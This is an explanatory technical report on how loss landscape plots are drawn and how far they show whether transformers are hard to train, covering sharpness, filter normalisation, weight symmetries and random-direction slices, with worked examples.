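# Loss landscape plots as evidence about how hard transformers are to train

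## What a loss landscape is and what "hard to train" means

A loss landscape is the training error of a neural network as a function of all its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each setting of the weights is a point, the error is the height of the ground there, and training is a walk downhill from a starting point that is usually random. The landscape has as many horizontal dimensions as the network has weights, which can be hundreds of billions, so researchers plot the loss along only one or two directions through a chosen point. They often offer the resulting curves and surfaces as evidence that one network will train more easily than another. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) describe the intuition behind such plots, which is that gradient-based methods reach the bottom of a smooth landscape quickly and can get trapped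 in a rough one. Whether that holds for transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, depends a good deal on what "flat" and "hard to train" mean.

### Weights, loss and slope

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes a network as layers of neurons that feed one another. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a bias (another adjustable number), and passes the total through a fixed function. Let θ be the list of all the weights and biases, which the rest of this text calls the weights. The loss, L(θ), is a single number that measures how badly the network with those weights does on its training data. Training is the search for a θ that makes L(θ) small.

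The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so gradient descent steps the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the data, so the gradient is a noisy estimate of the true one.

Most transformers are trained with Adam instead of this plain rule. Adam is an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. So each weight moves by very roughly the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or tiny.

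### Curvature, and the two meanings of "flat"

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, and the Hessian, H(θ) = ∇²L(θ), describes how that slope changes nearby. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. A network with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers work with a few of its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. A large positive eigenvalue means a narrow valley, an eigenvalue near zero means the slope hardly changes in that direction, and a negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downward. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most. For Adam, the relevant quantity is preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest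 eigenvalue after rescaling each weight as Adam does.

Slope and curvature come together in the standard approximation for the loss after a small step d:

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·d + ½ d·H(θ)d

When d is a gradient descent step with learning rate η, the slope term lowers the loss by η times the squared length of the gradient. In a valley, the curvature term raises the loss in proportion to η², so it outweighs the slope term when η is too large. Sharpness therefore limits the learning rate, to about 2/λ_max for plain gradient descent.

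"Flat" can mean low curvature or a small gradient, and the two have almost opposite implications for training. Consider two landscapes with a single weight w, with losses 10 − 2w and 10 − 0.001w. Both are straight lines with zero curvature, so sharpness cannot tell them apart. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by 0.4 on the first line and by one ten-millionth on the second, a ratio of four million. Adam reduces the ratio to two thousand, because it moves w by about 0.1 per step in either case. The first line is about as easy to descend as a landscape can be, while the second is practically a plateau. So a claim that a network has a "flat" starting region suggests easy training if it means low curvature with a clear slope, but hard training if the slope is also close to zero.

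A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls. One cause is a small slope, which occurs around saddle points, where the slope is zero and the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning*, from Dive into Deep Learning, lists saddle points among the most vexing obstacles in the field, along with local minima and vanishing gradients. But the loss can also plateau where the slope is not small. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained language models with 93 and 170 million weights and cut the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its peak, to 16 steps. The loss reliably plateaued at about the point where warm-up ended. They attribute this to excess curvature, because close to the largest stable learning rate an update can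 overshoot the valley floor and land at nearly the same loss on the far side, so the guaranteed decrease in loss per step shrinks to nothing.

### What a transformer computes, and where its loss starts

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, write the smallest useful version as a chain of functions:

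output = LM ∘ (Id + MLP) ∘ (Id + Attn) ∘ Embed

The functions apply from right to left. Embed turns each token into a vector. Attn is attention, which lets each position collect information from itself and earlier positions, weighted by how well their vectors match. MLP is a feed-forward network, two layers of neurons that process each position separately. The "Id +" in front of both is a residual connection, so each adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Layer normalisation, which the formula leaves implicit, rescales each vector to a standard size before it enters a layer. Large models repeat the attention and feed-forward pair dozens of times. The last function, LM, produces one score for every token in the vocabulary.

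The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the loss at each position is −ln p for the token that came next. The height of the landscape is the average loss over all positions.

A language model with random weights starts with a loss near ln V, where V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, because its scores carry no information about the text and every token gets a probability near 1/V. For GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, V is 50,257 and the starting loss is about 10.8. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that if the starting scores are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance s², the expected loss is slightly higher, about ln V + s²/2. The correct token's score is zero on average, but the sum in the denominator of the softmax is about V·exp(s²/2), larger than the V it would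 be if every score were zero. A variance of 1 therefore adds about 0.5 to the loss. Under µP, a scheme for scaling weights so that settings tuned on a small model carry over to a wide one, the excess is close to zero, and in the paper's worked example it is 0.003 at a width of 4,096. The derivation assumes that the output layer does not share its weights with the input embedding, though in some models it does.

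A measurement on a real model is consistent with this. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) reports the entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, for a 125-million-weight model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The average across 71 verb contexts was 8.857, which is 98.3% of the maximum, ln 8,192 = 9.011. This was measured at the first saved checkpoint, so the model may already have had a little training.

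Reasonably scaled language models with the same vocabulary thus all start at nearly the same loss, and that starting loss is almost no help in predicting which of them will train well. A first loss far above ln V usually means there is a mistake in the scale of the output layer. Because text is partly unpredictable, no model can push its loss on fresh text below the entropy of the data given the context. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) shows the whole descent in a case where this limit can be computed exactly. Its transformers predict the second token of an artificial language from the first, and their loss falls from ln V to that conditional entropy.

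### Four ways for a run to disappoint

"Hard to train" covers at least four different outcomes between that ceiling and that floor.

The most dramatic is divergence, or its temporary form, the loss spike. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a spike in the pre-training of a 375-billion-weight model. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Guessing uniformly among 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only 12.5, so the model had become much worse than an untrained one. The team resumed from a checkpoint 55 steps earlier, but the loss kept spiking at nearly the same place until they went back to step 196,000. During pre-training they rolled the model back 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. Across this model and five smaller ones, half of the 977 spike episodes came after the first 40% of the run.

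Some runs diverge more slowly and never recover. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained two 404-million-weight models whose loss curves nearly coincided for most of training, until the loss of the one with the higher learning rate turned upward for good. They attribute the failure to movement in a direction where a loss landscape plot would have been flat. Adding the same vector to every row of the output layer shifts all the scores equally, and a common shift doesn't change the softmax output, so in exact arithmetic the loss is constant along that direction. Adam still drifts along it. As the scores grow, 16-bit arithmetic loses the small differences between them that determine the prediction, and the loss climbs. Computing the output layer in 32-bit arithmetic kept the runs stable for as long as the experiments lasted.

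A run can also stall. Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence modulo 17. The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150 and then dropped abruptly. Often the model has already learned something when the stall begins. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), a small two-layer model is trained on a task that depends on the previous two tokens. Its loss first falls to a plateau, where the model predicts from the previous token alone, and stays there for an extended period before the model learns to use both.

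When convergence is slow, the loss keeps falling without a stall or a sudden drop, but not fast enough for the budget. Preventing spikes sometimes causes this. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that a much lower learning rate prevented spikes in MIST, a set of chemistry models, but slowed convergence and left the final loss higher. Convergence speed also depends on the data. In the artificial-language experiments above, the time the loss took to fall halfway from its ceiling to its floor grew in proportion to V when the grammar was dense but only to √V when it was sparse, although both kinds of run started at the same loss, ln V.

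The last possibility is that the network is too small for the task, so longer training won't help. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style transformers on random strings, which can only be memorised, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. It is hard to tell this kind of limit apart from slow convergence. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given set of random facts, with extensive tuning and up to 40,000 passes over the data. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, far more slowly than earlier experiments had suggested. Basareh and colleagues attribute much of the gap to short training and limited tuning in the earlier work. One earlier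 study trained for only 50 to 200 passes, although its own analysis showed recall improving up to about 1,000, so its models seemed to have reached capacity partly because training stopped too soon.

All four outcomes concern the training loss. Poor generalisation, in which a network fits its training data but does badly on new examples, is a separate problem, and most research on "flat minima" is about it. The idea is that a solution in a wide basin tolerates the difference between training data and new data better than one in a narrow basin. Kalra and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with flatter solutions generalising better in some settings and worse in others. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) compares the curvature of learned solutions with that of a hand-built one. It uses "sharpness" for the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, whereas this report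 uses it for the largest eigenvalue. Such results concern the curvature where training ends, so they are not evidence that a run with a flat starting region will go well.

Curvature at the starting point is some evidence of how training will go. Kalra and colleagues note that networks with flatter starting points typically end up performing better, and the link between sharpness and the learning rate gives a reason to expect trouble in the first steps when the landscape is sharply curved. If the landscape has no slope at the start, training should stall early. It is much less clear how a plot of the starting region could reveal a spike 199,000 steps later, a plateau that the model reaches only after an initial descent, or a lack of capacity, which depends on the lowest point anywhere in the landscape.

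## How the plots are drawn

To draw a loss landscape plot, researchers measure the loss on a grid of points around a chosen setting of the weights, without any training along the way. Many plots follow the recipe that Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, worked out on image classifiers:

1. Choose a centre θ*, usually the weights before training or after it.
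2. Draw two directions, δ and η. Each is a list of numbers as long as θ*, typically random Gaussian draws. (η is the customary symbol for the second direction and has nothing to do with the learning rate here.)
3. Rescale the directions, so that one unit of movement is comparable between networks.
4. Choose a range for the step sizes α and β, often −1 to 1, and a number of grid points.
5. At every grid point, set the weights to θ* + αδ + βη and compute the loss on a fixed set of data, which gives f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη).
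6. Join points of equal loss into contours, or draw the values as a surface.

A one-dimensional plot drops β and shows a curve. For two-dimensional plots, Li and colleagues used a 51 × 51 grid by default, which requires 2,601 loss evaluations. This took about an hour for a 56-layer image classifier on a workstation with four GPUs. Their most detailed plots used a 251 × 251 grid, which has about 24 times as many points.

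### Choices that change the picture

The point on which a plot is centred probably matters most for questions about trainability. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) plotted the loss landscapes of small networks that solve differential equations, using nine pairs of random directions. The plots showed smooth bowls around the trained weights but saddles around the same networks' random starting weights. So plots centred on trained weights, such as those of Li and colleagues, do not show the landscape where training begins.

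Next, researchers choose which directions to plot. Random directions are the default, and they show roughly the average curvature, so the plot can leave out a few steep valleys. Some researchers instead plot the line toward another set of weights, and others use eigenvectors of the Hessian. The top eigenvector gives the steepest valley by construction, and the loss is almost flat along an eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard moved away from a trained network along the flattest eigenvector, recomputing it at each of 500 steps. They got up to 20 units away from a solution whose length was about 8, and the loss changed by less than a billionth. A plot of that path alone would make the whole landscape look flat.

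Plots along random directions also don't show the path that training took. Two random vectors in n dimensions have an expected cosine similarity of roughly √(2/πn), which is about 0.000025 for a billion weights, so the training path is almost perpendicular to nearly any random plane. To plot paths, Li and colleagues used the two directions in which the weights had varied most during training, which captured between 40% and 90% of the variation.

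The range of a plot affects which features it can show. Under the rescaling that Li and colleagues recommend, α = 1 moves the weights by as much as their own size, and a training step is far smaller than that. Suppose a typical starting weight is 0.02 and Adam's learning rate is 0.0001. One step then moves the weight by about 0.5% of its size, while neighbouring points on a 51-point grid from −1 to 1 are 4% apart. About eight steps in the same direction would fit between the centre and the next grid point. Such a plot is too coarse to show what makes the first few steps overshoot, even though that determines whether the run diverges.

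The colour scale can affect whether a valley is visible. If the loss runs from 0.01 to 10, the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 takes up less than 1% of a linear scale but a third of a logarithmic one. When Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard plotted the logarithm of one of their losses along a direction that leaves the network's output unchanged, that direction appeared as a long trench.

Step 5 uses fixed data because sampling new data at each grid point would add noise to the plot. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard tested this by training the same kind of network with two different losses and drawing 100 new random data points at every grid point. The plot for one loss kept its bowl shape but became somewhat rough. The plot for the other looked like pure noise, because that loss's variance across data points was five orders of magnitude larger. Fixing the batch removes this noise, but the plot then shows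 the landscape of that batch, which can differ from that of the full training set if the batch is small.

### Why the directions need rescaling

Step 3 exists because weights of very different sizes can compute the same function. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones as they are. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

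The smallest example has two weights. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its target is to return the input 1 unchanged, so the loss is

L = (ab − 1)²

Every pair with ab = 1 solves the task perfectly. There, the second derivatives are 2b² for a, 2a² for b and 2 for the mixed term. The eigenvalues of this Hessian are 0 and 2(a² + b²), and the sharpness is the larger one. It is 4 at a = b = 1 and 200.02 at a = 10, b = 0.1, even though both networks return exactly their input.

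A plot with unscaled directions shows the same discrepancy. Add 0.1 to both weights. The first network's loss rises from 0 to (1.1 × 1.1 − 1)² = 0.044, and the second's to (10.1 × 0.2 − 1)² = 1.04. Now change each weight in proportion to its own size instead, to a(1 + αu) and b(1 + αv). The product becomes ab(1 + αu)(1 + αv), and because ab = 1 the loss is

((1 + αu)(1 + αv) − 1)²

Neither a nor b appears in this expression, so the two plots are identical.

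Filter normalisation applies the idea to whole networks. A filter is a small block of weights that an image network slides across its input, and in an ordinary layer the equivalent is the set of weights feeding one neuron. Li and colleagues draw a random direction d and replace each of its blocks by

d_ij ← (d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) · ‖θ_ij‖

where i is the layer, j is the filter, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Each block of the direction keeps its random orientation and takes on the size of the matching block of weights.

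The block has to be this small because each neuron can be rescaled separately. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for a network with one hidden layer, where every neuron has its own free scaling factor. Matching only the total size of a layer does not remove those factors. Li and colleagues found filter-level scaling more accurate than layer-level scaling. With layer-level scaling, one of their solutions looked flatter than another but had a worse test error.

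"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" shows that unscaled plots can mislead. It compares two versions of VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. One was trained with batches of 128 images and the other with batches of 8,192, and the loss was plotted along the straight line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one, which fits the common belief that small batches lead to flatter solutions. When the experiment was repeated with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update, the large-batch solution looked considerably flatter, although the small-batch solution still did better on test images.

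The size of the weights explains this. Small batches mean many more updates per pass over the data, about 390 rather than six or seven, so weight decay shrinks the small-batch weights much further. Without weight decay, the large-batch run ended with smaller weights. VGG-9 rescales the output of its layers to a standard variance, so the size of the weights doesn't affect what it computes, but a perturbation of fixed size has a larger effect when the weights are small. With filter-normalised directions, the large-batch solutions looked slightly sharper, and sharpness now matched test error.

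The method has limits even for image networks. *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) identifies its dependence on randomly chosen directions as a significant limit. In the two-weight example, each weight is its own block, so filter normalisation leaves only the signs of the direction to chance. If both weights grow by 10%, the loss rises to 0.044, but if one grows by 10% and the other shrinks by 10%, it rises to only 0.0001. Large networks average over many such pairs, and when Li and colleagues drew ten different directions for VGG-9, the curves were very close in shape. Repeated two-dimensional plots of a harder-to-train network differed visibly but stayed equally chaotic. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that the loss of some networks exploded even under filter normalisation, which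 limits how far the weights move but does not stop the outputs of the layers from changing uncontrollably.

Filter normalisation can also hide differences that matter for training. Li and colleagues justified it by the match between sharpness and test error, and for that purpose the difference between (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) is an artefact. But plain gradient descent is stable near the first solution for learning rates up to 2/4 = 0.5, and near the second only up to 2/200.02, or about 0.01. The difference also affects Adam, since changing b by 0.01 shifts the product ab by 0.01 in the first network and by 0.1 in the second. A filter-normalised plot looks the same for both networks, so it omits a difference that affects which learning rates will work.

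### Grouping the weights of a transformer

Transformers have no convolutional filters, so the person drawing the plot must decide which weights count as a block. A query or key matrix could be one block, or be split by attention head, row or column. An embedding matrix could be one block or have one per token. People commonly leave out weights that are single numbers, such as the scale factors in normalisation layers, as Li and colleagues did with the corresponding weights in their image networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), which used filter normalisation on simpler networks, says that finding the right layers in new architectures may be cumbersome, though its main conclusions mostly held without the procedure.

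These choices can change how smooth the plot looks. For example, suppose a matrix has two rows, one of length 1 and one of length 0.01. If the matrix is a single block, a random direction spreads its length about evenly between the rows, so each row moves by roughly 0.7, which is 70 times the length of the smaller row. If each row is its own block, the smaller row moves by 0.01. The plot could look jagged in the first case and smooth in the second, even though the network and its weights are the same.

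Leaving out a block of weights can matter as much as resizing it. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) compares the average sharpness of embeddings, attention matrices, feed-forward layers and normalisation weights, and derives how it depends on the size and number of the weights in each. A plot that holds the normalisation weights fixed therefore leaves out a part of the network with its own curvature. Two transformer plots are comparable only if their makers grouped the weights the same way, and a plot is hard to interpret without a description of the grouping.

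### Symmetries that filter normalisation misses

Attention has a further redundancy that no choice of blocks removes. An attention head computes its output as

softmax(X Q Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d_k) X V O

where X holds the token vectors, Q, K, V and O are the query, key, value and output matrices, and d_k is the number of query dimensions. Q and K appear only as the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Q by QA⁻¹ and K by KAᵀ therefore changes nothing, because A⁻¹ and A cancel in the middle. The same holds for V and O.

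*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this symmetry among several others in transformers. Attention heads can be swapped, which creates identical copies of a solution elsewhere in the landscape, and weights that feed a normalisation layer can be rescaled. It also lists the flat direction in the output layer that caused the slowly diverging run described earlier. Each continuous symmetry produces directions along which the loss is exactly constant. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) adds that part of an optimiser's updates may move along these directions without changing any prediction, so they could slow training as well as make plots harder to interpret.

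Filter normalisation corrects for the attention symmetry when A only stretches or shrinks individual dimensions, because the columns of Q and K then change size in inverse proportion and the rescaling compensates. It doesn't help when A mixes dimensions. For example, suppose a head has two dimensions, Q and K both have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and A has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). The new Q has rows (1, −10) and (0, 1), the new K has rows (1, 0) and (10, 1), and QKᵀ is unchanged. But each matrix now has one column of length 1 and one of length about 10, and the short column of each pairs with the long column of the other. Filter-normalised perturbations of the new weights therefore change the attention scores by about ten times as much as before, so the head would look much sharper although it computes the same function.

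Da Silva, Dangel and Oore calculate the extent of this redundancy in *Hide & Seek* (ICML 2025). A layer with a single head and square matrices of width d has 4d² weights, and the two symmetries make 2d² of them, or half, redundant. The share is smaller in practice because models use several heads. With H heads of width d/H, there are 2d²/H redundant dimensions, which is about 4% of the attention weights in a model with 12 heads. Many recent models also encode word order by rotating queries and keys, and then only matrices A that commute with the rotations leave the output unchanged. The value and output matrices keep their full symmetry.

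A small share of the weights can still spoil a sharpness measurement, because a mixing matrix can make the apparent curvature arbitrarily large. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) had already found that sharpness in transformers correlated poorly with performance on new data and instead tracked training settings such as the learning rate. That study used adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in loss when each weight can move in proportion to its size. This measure corrects for the rescaling in the two-weight example but not for mixing.

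Da Silva and colleagues replaced it with geodesic sharpness, which treats all the weight settings that these mixings connect as a single point and measures perturbations by a distance that is the same for every equivalent setting. The perturbations follow curved paths, which they approximate to second order, because straight lines in the raw weights don't respect the symmetry. They kept the older, proportional rule for the feed-forward and normalisation weights.

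They then checked how well each measure ranked trained models by generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. The table gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The two geodesic columns use different definitions of distance, both of which respect the symmetry.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first distance | Geodesic, second distance |
|---|---|---|---|
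| 72 image transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT text models fine-tuned to judge sentence pairs | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Accounting for the symmetry strengthened the correlation in both cases, which is good evidence that the older measure partly reflected an artefact. But the sign of the correlation differed, with the sharpest image models and the flattest text models generalising best. Da Silva and colleagues say that this difference limits the measure's use for prediction until someone explains it. Some theorists are also correcting for symmetry. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026), for example, defines flatness only after removing the symmetries and derives bounds on generalisation from it.

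But removing the symmetry isn't clearly an improvement for a plot of the starting weights, for the same reason as in the two-weight example. Da Silva and colleagues plot the ordinary gradient of such a network and show that its length varies between weight settings that compute the same function. Gradient descent updates the raw weights, so two starting points that compute the same function can train at different speeds.

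### Topological summaries instead of contours

Readers have to compare contour plots by eye, and each plot shows only two directions. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that avoids both limits. It computes the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, usually two to five of them, and evaluates the loss on a grid spanning all of them. It then extracts the shape of the loss over that grid without plotting the grid.

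If water rose over the landscape, a separate pool would form at each local minimum, and neighbouring pools would join at saddle points. The package records the heights at which each pool appears and merges, and the difference is the persistence of that basin. A merge tree shows the pools as branches that join, and a persistence barcode shows each pool as a bar whose length is its persistence. Long bars represent deep basins behind high barriers, and short bars represent small bumps.

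The package also condenses the landscape into a single number, the saddle–minimum average distance, or SMAD:

SMAD = (1/|S|) Σ (p_i / R) · (w_i / N)

Here |S| is the number of basins, p_i is the persistence of basin i, R is the difference between the highest and lowest loss on the grid, w_i is the number of grid points in basin i, and N is the total number of grid points. Suppose a grid of 100 points has losses from 0 to 2 and two basins that merge at a loss of 1. One basin has its bottom at 0 and contains 60 points, and the other has its bottom at 0.5 and contains 40. SMAD is then ½ × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.2. If the basins merged at 0.6 instead, SMAD would be 0.1, so a lower barrier gives a lower score.

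Chen, Hadler and colleagues read a low SMAD as a smooth landscape. But SMAD is an average over basins, so it can fall when a surface gets rougher. If the surface in the first example also had eight tiny pits, the sum would hardly rise while the divisor went from two to ten, and SMAD would fall to about 0.04 or lower.

The tests of SMAD are encouraging but small. Among three image classifiers, SMAD was lowest for the well-trained one (0.130) and higher for an undertrained one (0.234) and one that had memorised its data (0.294). Adding residual connections to an image classifier cut SMAD by a factor of about 40 on average, but without the connections the standard deviation of SMAD across random seeds was larger than the mean. Across six models that predict the outcome of chemical reactions, SMAD correlated strongly with error on unfamiliar data (rank correlation 0.93). None of these tests compared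 SMAD with whether training diverged or stalled.

The most relevant case for language models is MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained from different random seeds. For one seed, Chen, Hadler and colleagues compared the landscape after 20,000 and 40,000 training steps. The sharpness rose from 5.5 to 24.1 and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues increased tenfold, so by both measures the model had moved into a much narrower valley. Meanwhile, SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065, and the contour plot changed from an irregular surface to a single basin. A landscape can therefore become sharper and simpler at the same time, and using "smooth" for both properties would lead to opposite conclusions from the two measurements. However, the grid had only 11 × 11 points, which is coarse for counting basins.

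Plotting the loss along more directions can also remove barriers that appear only in a lower-dimensional slice. In some of the chemistry models, basins that looked separate along three eigenvectors turned out to be parts of one connected valley along five. But the number of loss evaluations grows exponentially with the number of directions. With 11 points per direction, five directions need 161,051 evaluations. On a single GPU, a two-dimensional landscape took 73 seconds and a three-dimensional one took 927.

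## What a two-dimensional slice can hide

Most loss landscape plots use random directions. The curvature along a random direction is, on average, the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues, most of which are close to zero in a large network. A random slice can therefore look almost flat at a point where a few directions curve steeply, and it can look like a bowl at a saddle point.

### Curvature along a random direction

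Suppose the Hessian has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, one for each of the n weights, with perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ of length 1. Any direction d of length 1 is a mixture of these eigenvectors:

d = c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ, with c₁² + … + cₙ² = 1

The curvature along d is then

d·Hd = λ₁c₁² + … + λₙcₙ²

which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. A random direction favours no eigenvector over another, so every cᵢ² has the same expected value. That value must be 1/n, because the squares add up to 1. Therefore

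expected curvature = (λ₁ + … + λₙ) / n

The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace of the Hessian, which also equals the sum of its diagonal entries.

Suppose a network with 10⁸ weights has a Hessian with 100 eigenvalues of 1,000 and the rest zero. Its sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, is 1,000. The eigenvalues add up to 100,000, so the expected curvature along a random direction is 0.001, a million times smaller. By the quadratic approximation, moving one unit along a steep eigenvector raises the loss by 500, while moving one unit in a random direction raises it by about 0.0005. Plotting more random directions doesn't help, because the curvature varies by only about 14% from one to the next. Ten such plots would look similar however steep the steepest directions are.

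If 50 of the zero eigenvalues are changed to −1,000, the sum falls to 50,000 and the expected curvature to 0.0005, which is still positive. About 99 random planes in 100 would show a bowl, even though the loss curves steeply downward along 50 perpendicular directions. Changing 10,000 of the zero eigenvalues to −5 instead would give the same expected curvature, so that average can't distinguish a few steep descents from many shallow ones.

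The average curvature also leaves out interactions between weights, because the trace sums only the diagonal entries of the Hessian. In the two-weight network from the previous section, with loss (ab − 1)², the slope and the second derivatives for a and b are all zero at a = b = 0. The mixed derivative is −2, so the eigenvalues are 2 and −2. The loss falls if a and b grow together and rises if one grows while the other shrinks, but the average curvature is zero. Such interactions are strong in language models. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) multiplied the Hessian of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights by random vectors, then repeated the calculation without the interactions between layers. Leaving them out caused an error that was on average 94% as large as the correct answer.

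Measurements of a real transformer's eigenvalues suggest that a gap of a million is not extreme. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) estimated the eigenvalues for a transformer with about 150 million weights. In the runs with small and medium batches, there were about as many large eigenvalues as tokens in the vocabulary (8,192), mostly belonging to the output layer, followed by a long tail of smaller ones. In the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that can't have negative eigenvalues, the i-th largest eigenvalue in the tail shrank roughly in proportion to 1/i. If all 150 million eigenvalues followed that rule exactly, the largest would be about eight million times the average.

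### Slopes, and the length of the directions

The slope of the loss along a direction d is ∇L·d. If the gradient has length 1, the steepest slope is 1, but the slope along a random direction of length 1 is only about 1/√n in size, where n is the number of weights, and is as likely to go up as down. For 10⁸ weights, that is about 10⁻⁴. A slice can therefore look flat at a point where there is a clear way down. It also can't distinguish the easy slope from the plateau, the two kinds of flat region described in the first section, because both would look flat.

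Filter-normalised directions are much longer, since each block of the direction is as long as the matching block of weights. If the 10⁸ weights have a typical size of 0.02, the whole direction has length 0.02 × √10⁸ = 200. Measured per unit of the step size α, slopes are then 200 times larger and curvatures 200² = 40,000 times larger. The curvature of 0.001 becomes 40, which makes the bowl easy to see, and the slope of 10⁻⁴ becomes 0.02. But the curvature along the steepest eigenvector, stretched to the same length, would be 40 million. With the 50 negative eigenvalues added, the slice would have a curvature of 20 and still look like a bowl.

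Longer directions also make the slope harder to see next to the curvature. On a 51-point grid from −1 to 1, the first point away from the centre is at α = 0.04. The slope changes the loss there by 0.0008, and the curvature changes it by 0.032, 40 times as much.

Filter normalisation also changes which curvatures count most. Let θⱼ be the j-th block of weights, nⱼ the number of weights in it, and Hⱼⱼ the part of the Hessian that belongs to it. The expected curvature of the slice is then

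Σⱼ ‖θⱼ‖² · trace(Hⱼⱼ) / nⱼ

This is still an average within each block, but blocks with large weights contribute more to the total.

Trained language models respond very differently to random and worst-case changes to their weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random perturbations to models with 7 to 8 billion weights and plotted their benchmark scores. The scores barely changed until the perturbation reached a certain size, beyond which the models lost all their abilities. Different random directions gave nearly identical curves. The researchers then used gradients to search for the worst direction of the same length. Along that direction, every score collapsed at the smallest distance in the plot. The flat region in the random-direction plots is partly due to the benchmarks, which count right and wrong answers.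 With benchmarks based on the probabilities that the model assigns, the landscape was smooth.

For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, Chen, Wei and colleagues also established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left its score on a safety benchmark unchanged, for perturbations of about 0.01 per weight. Testing 44 random directions without finding an exception would be enough to show this. But the result covers only random directions, and an optimiser doesn't pick its direction at random. After ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, the same model's safety score fell rapidly along the direction of that training.

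### Saddle points that look like bowls

Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, tested how often random planes reveal a saddle point, using simple functions whose Hessian eigenvalues are known exactly. One function had 1,000 eigenvalues of 1 and 800 of −1, so it curved downward along 44% of the eigenvectors. Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes showed a saddle.

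A later book chapter, *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), returned to the question. For a saddle whose Hessian had 500 eigenvalues of 1 and 500 of −1, about 30% of random planes failed to show the saddle, and averaging the Hessians of many planes gave a flat surface. With 800 eigenvalues of 1 and 200 of −1, the chance of seeing the saddle in a random plane was practically zero.

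Their remedy is to plot the loss along the eigenvectors with the largest positive and most negative eigenvalues. Finding them requires only products of the Hessian H with vectors, not the whole matrix. To compute Hv for a vector v, one pass of backpropagation gives the gradient, and backpropagating through the gradient's dot product with v gives Hv. An iterative solver uses such products to find the eigenvalue furthest from zero. Subtracting this eigenvalue from every eigenvalue moves it to zero and makes the opposite end of the spectrum the furthest away, so the same solver can find that end next.

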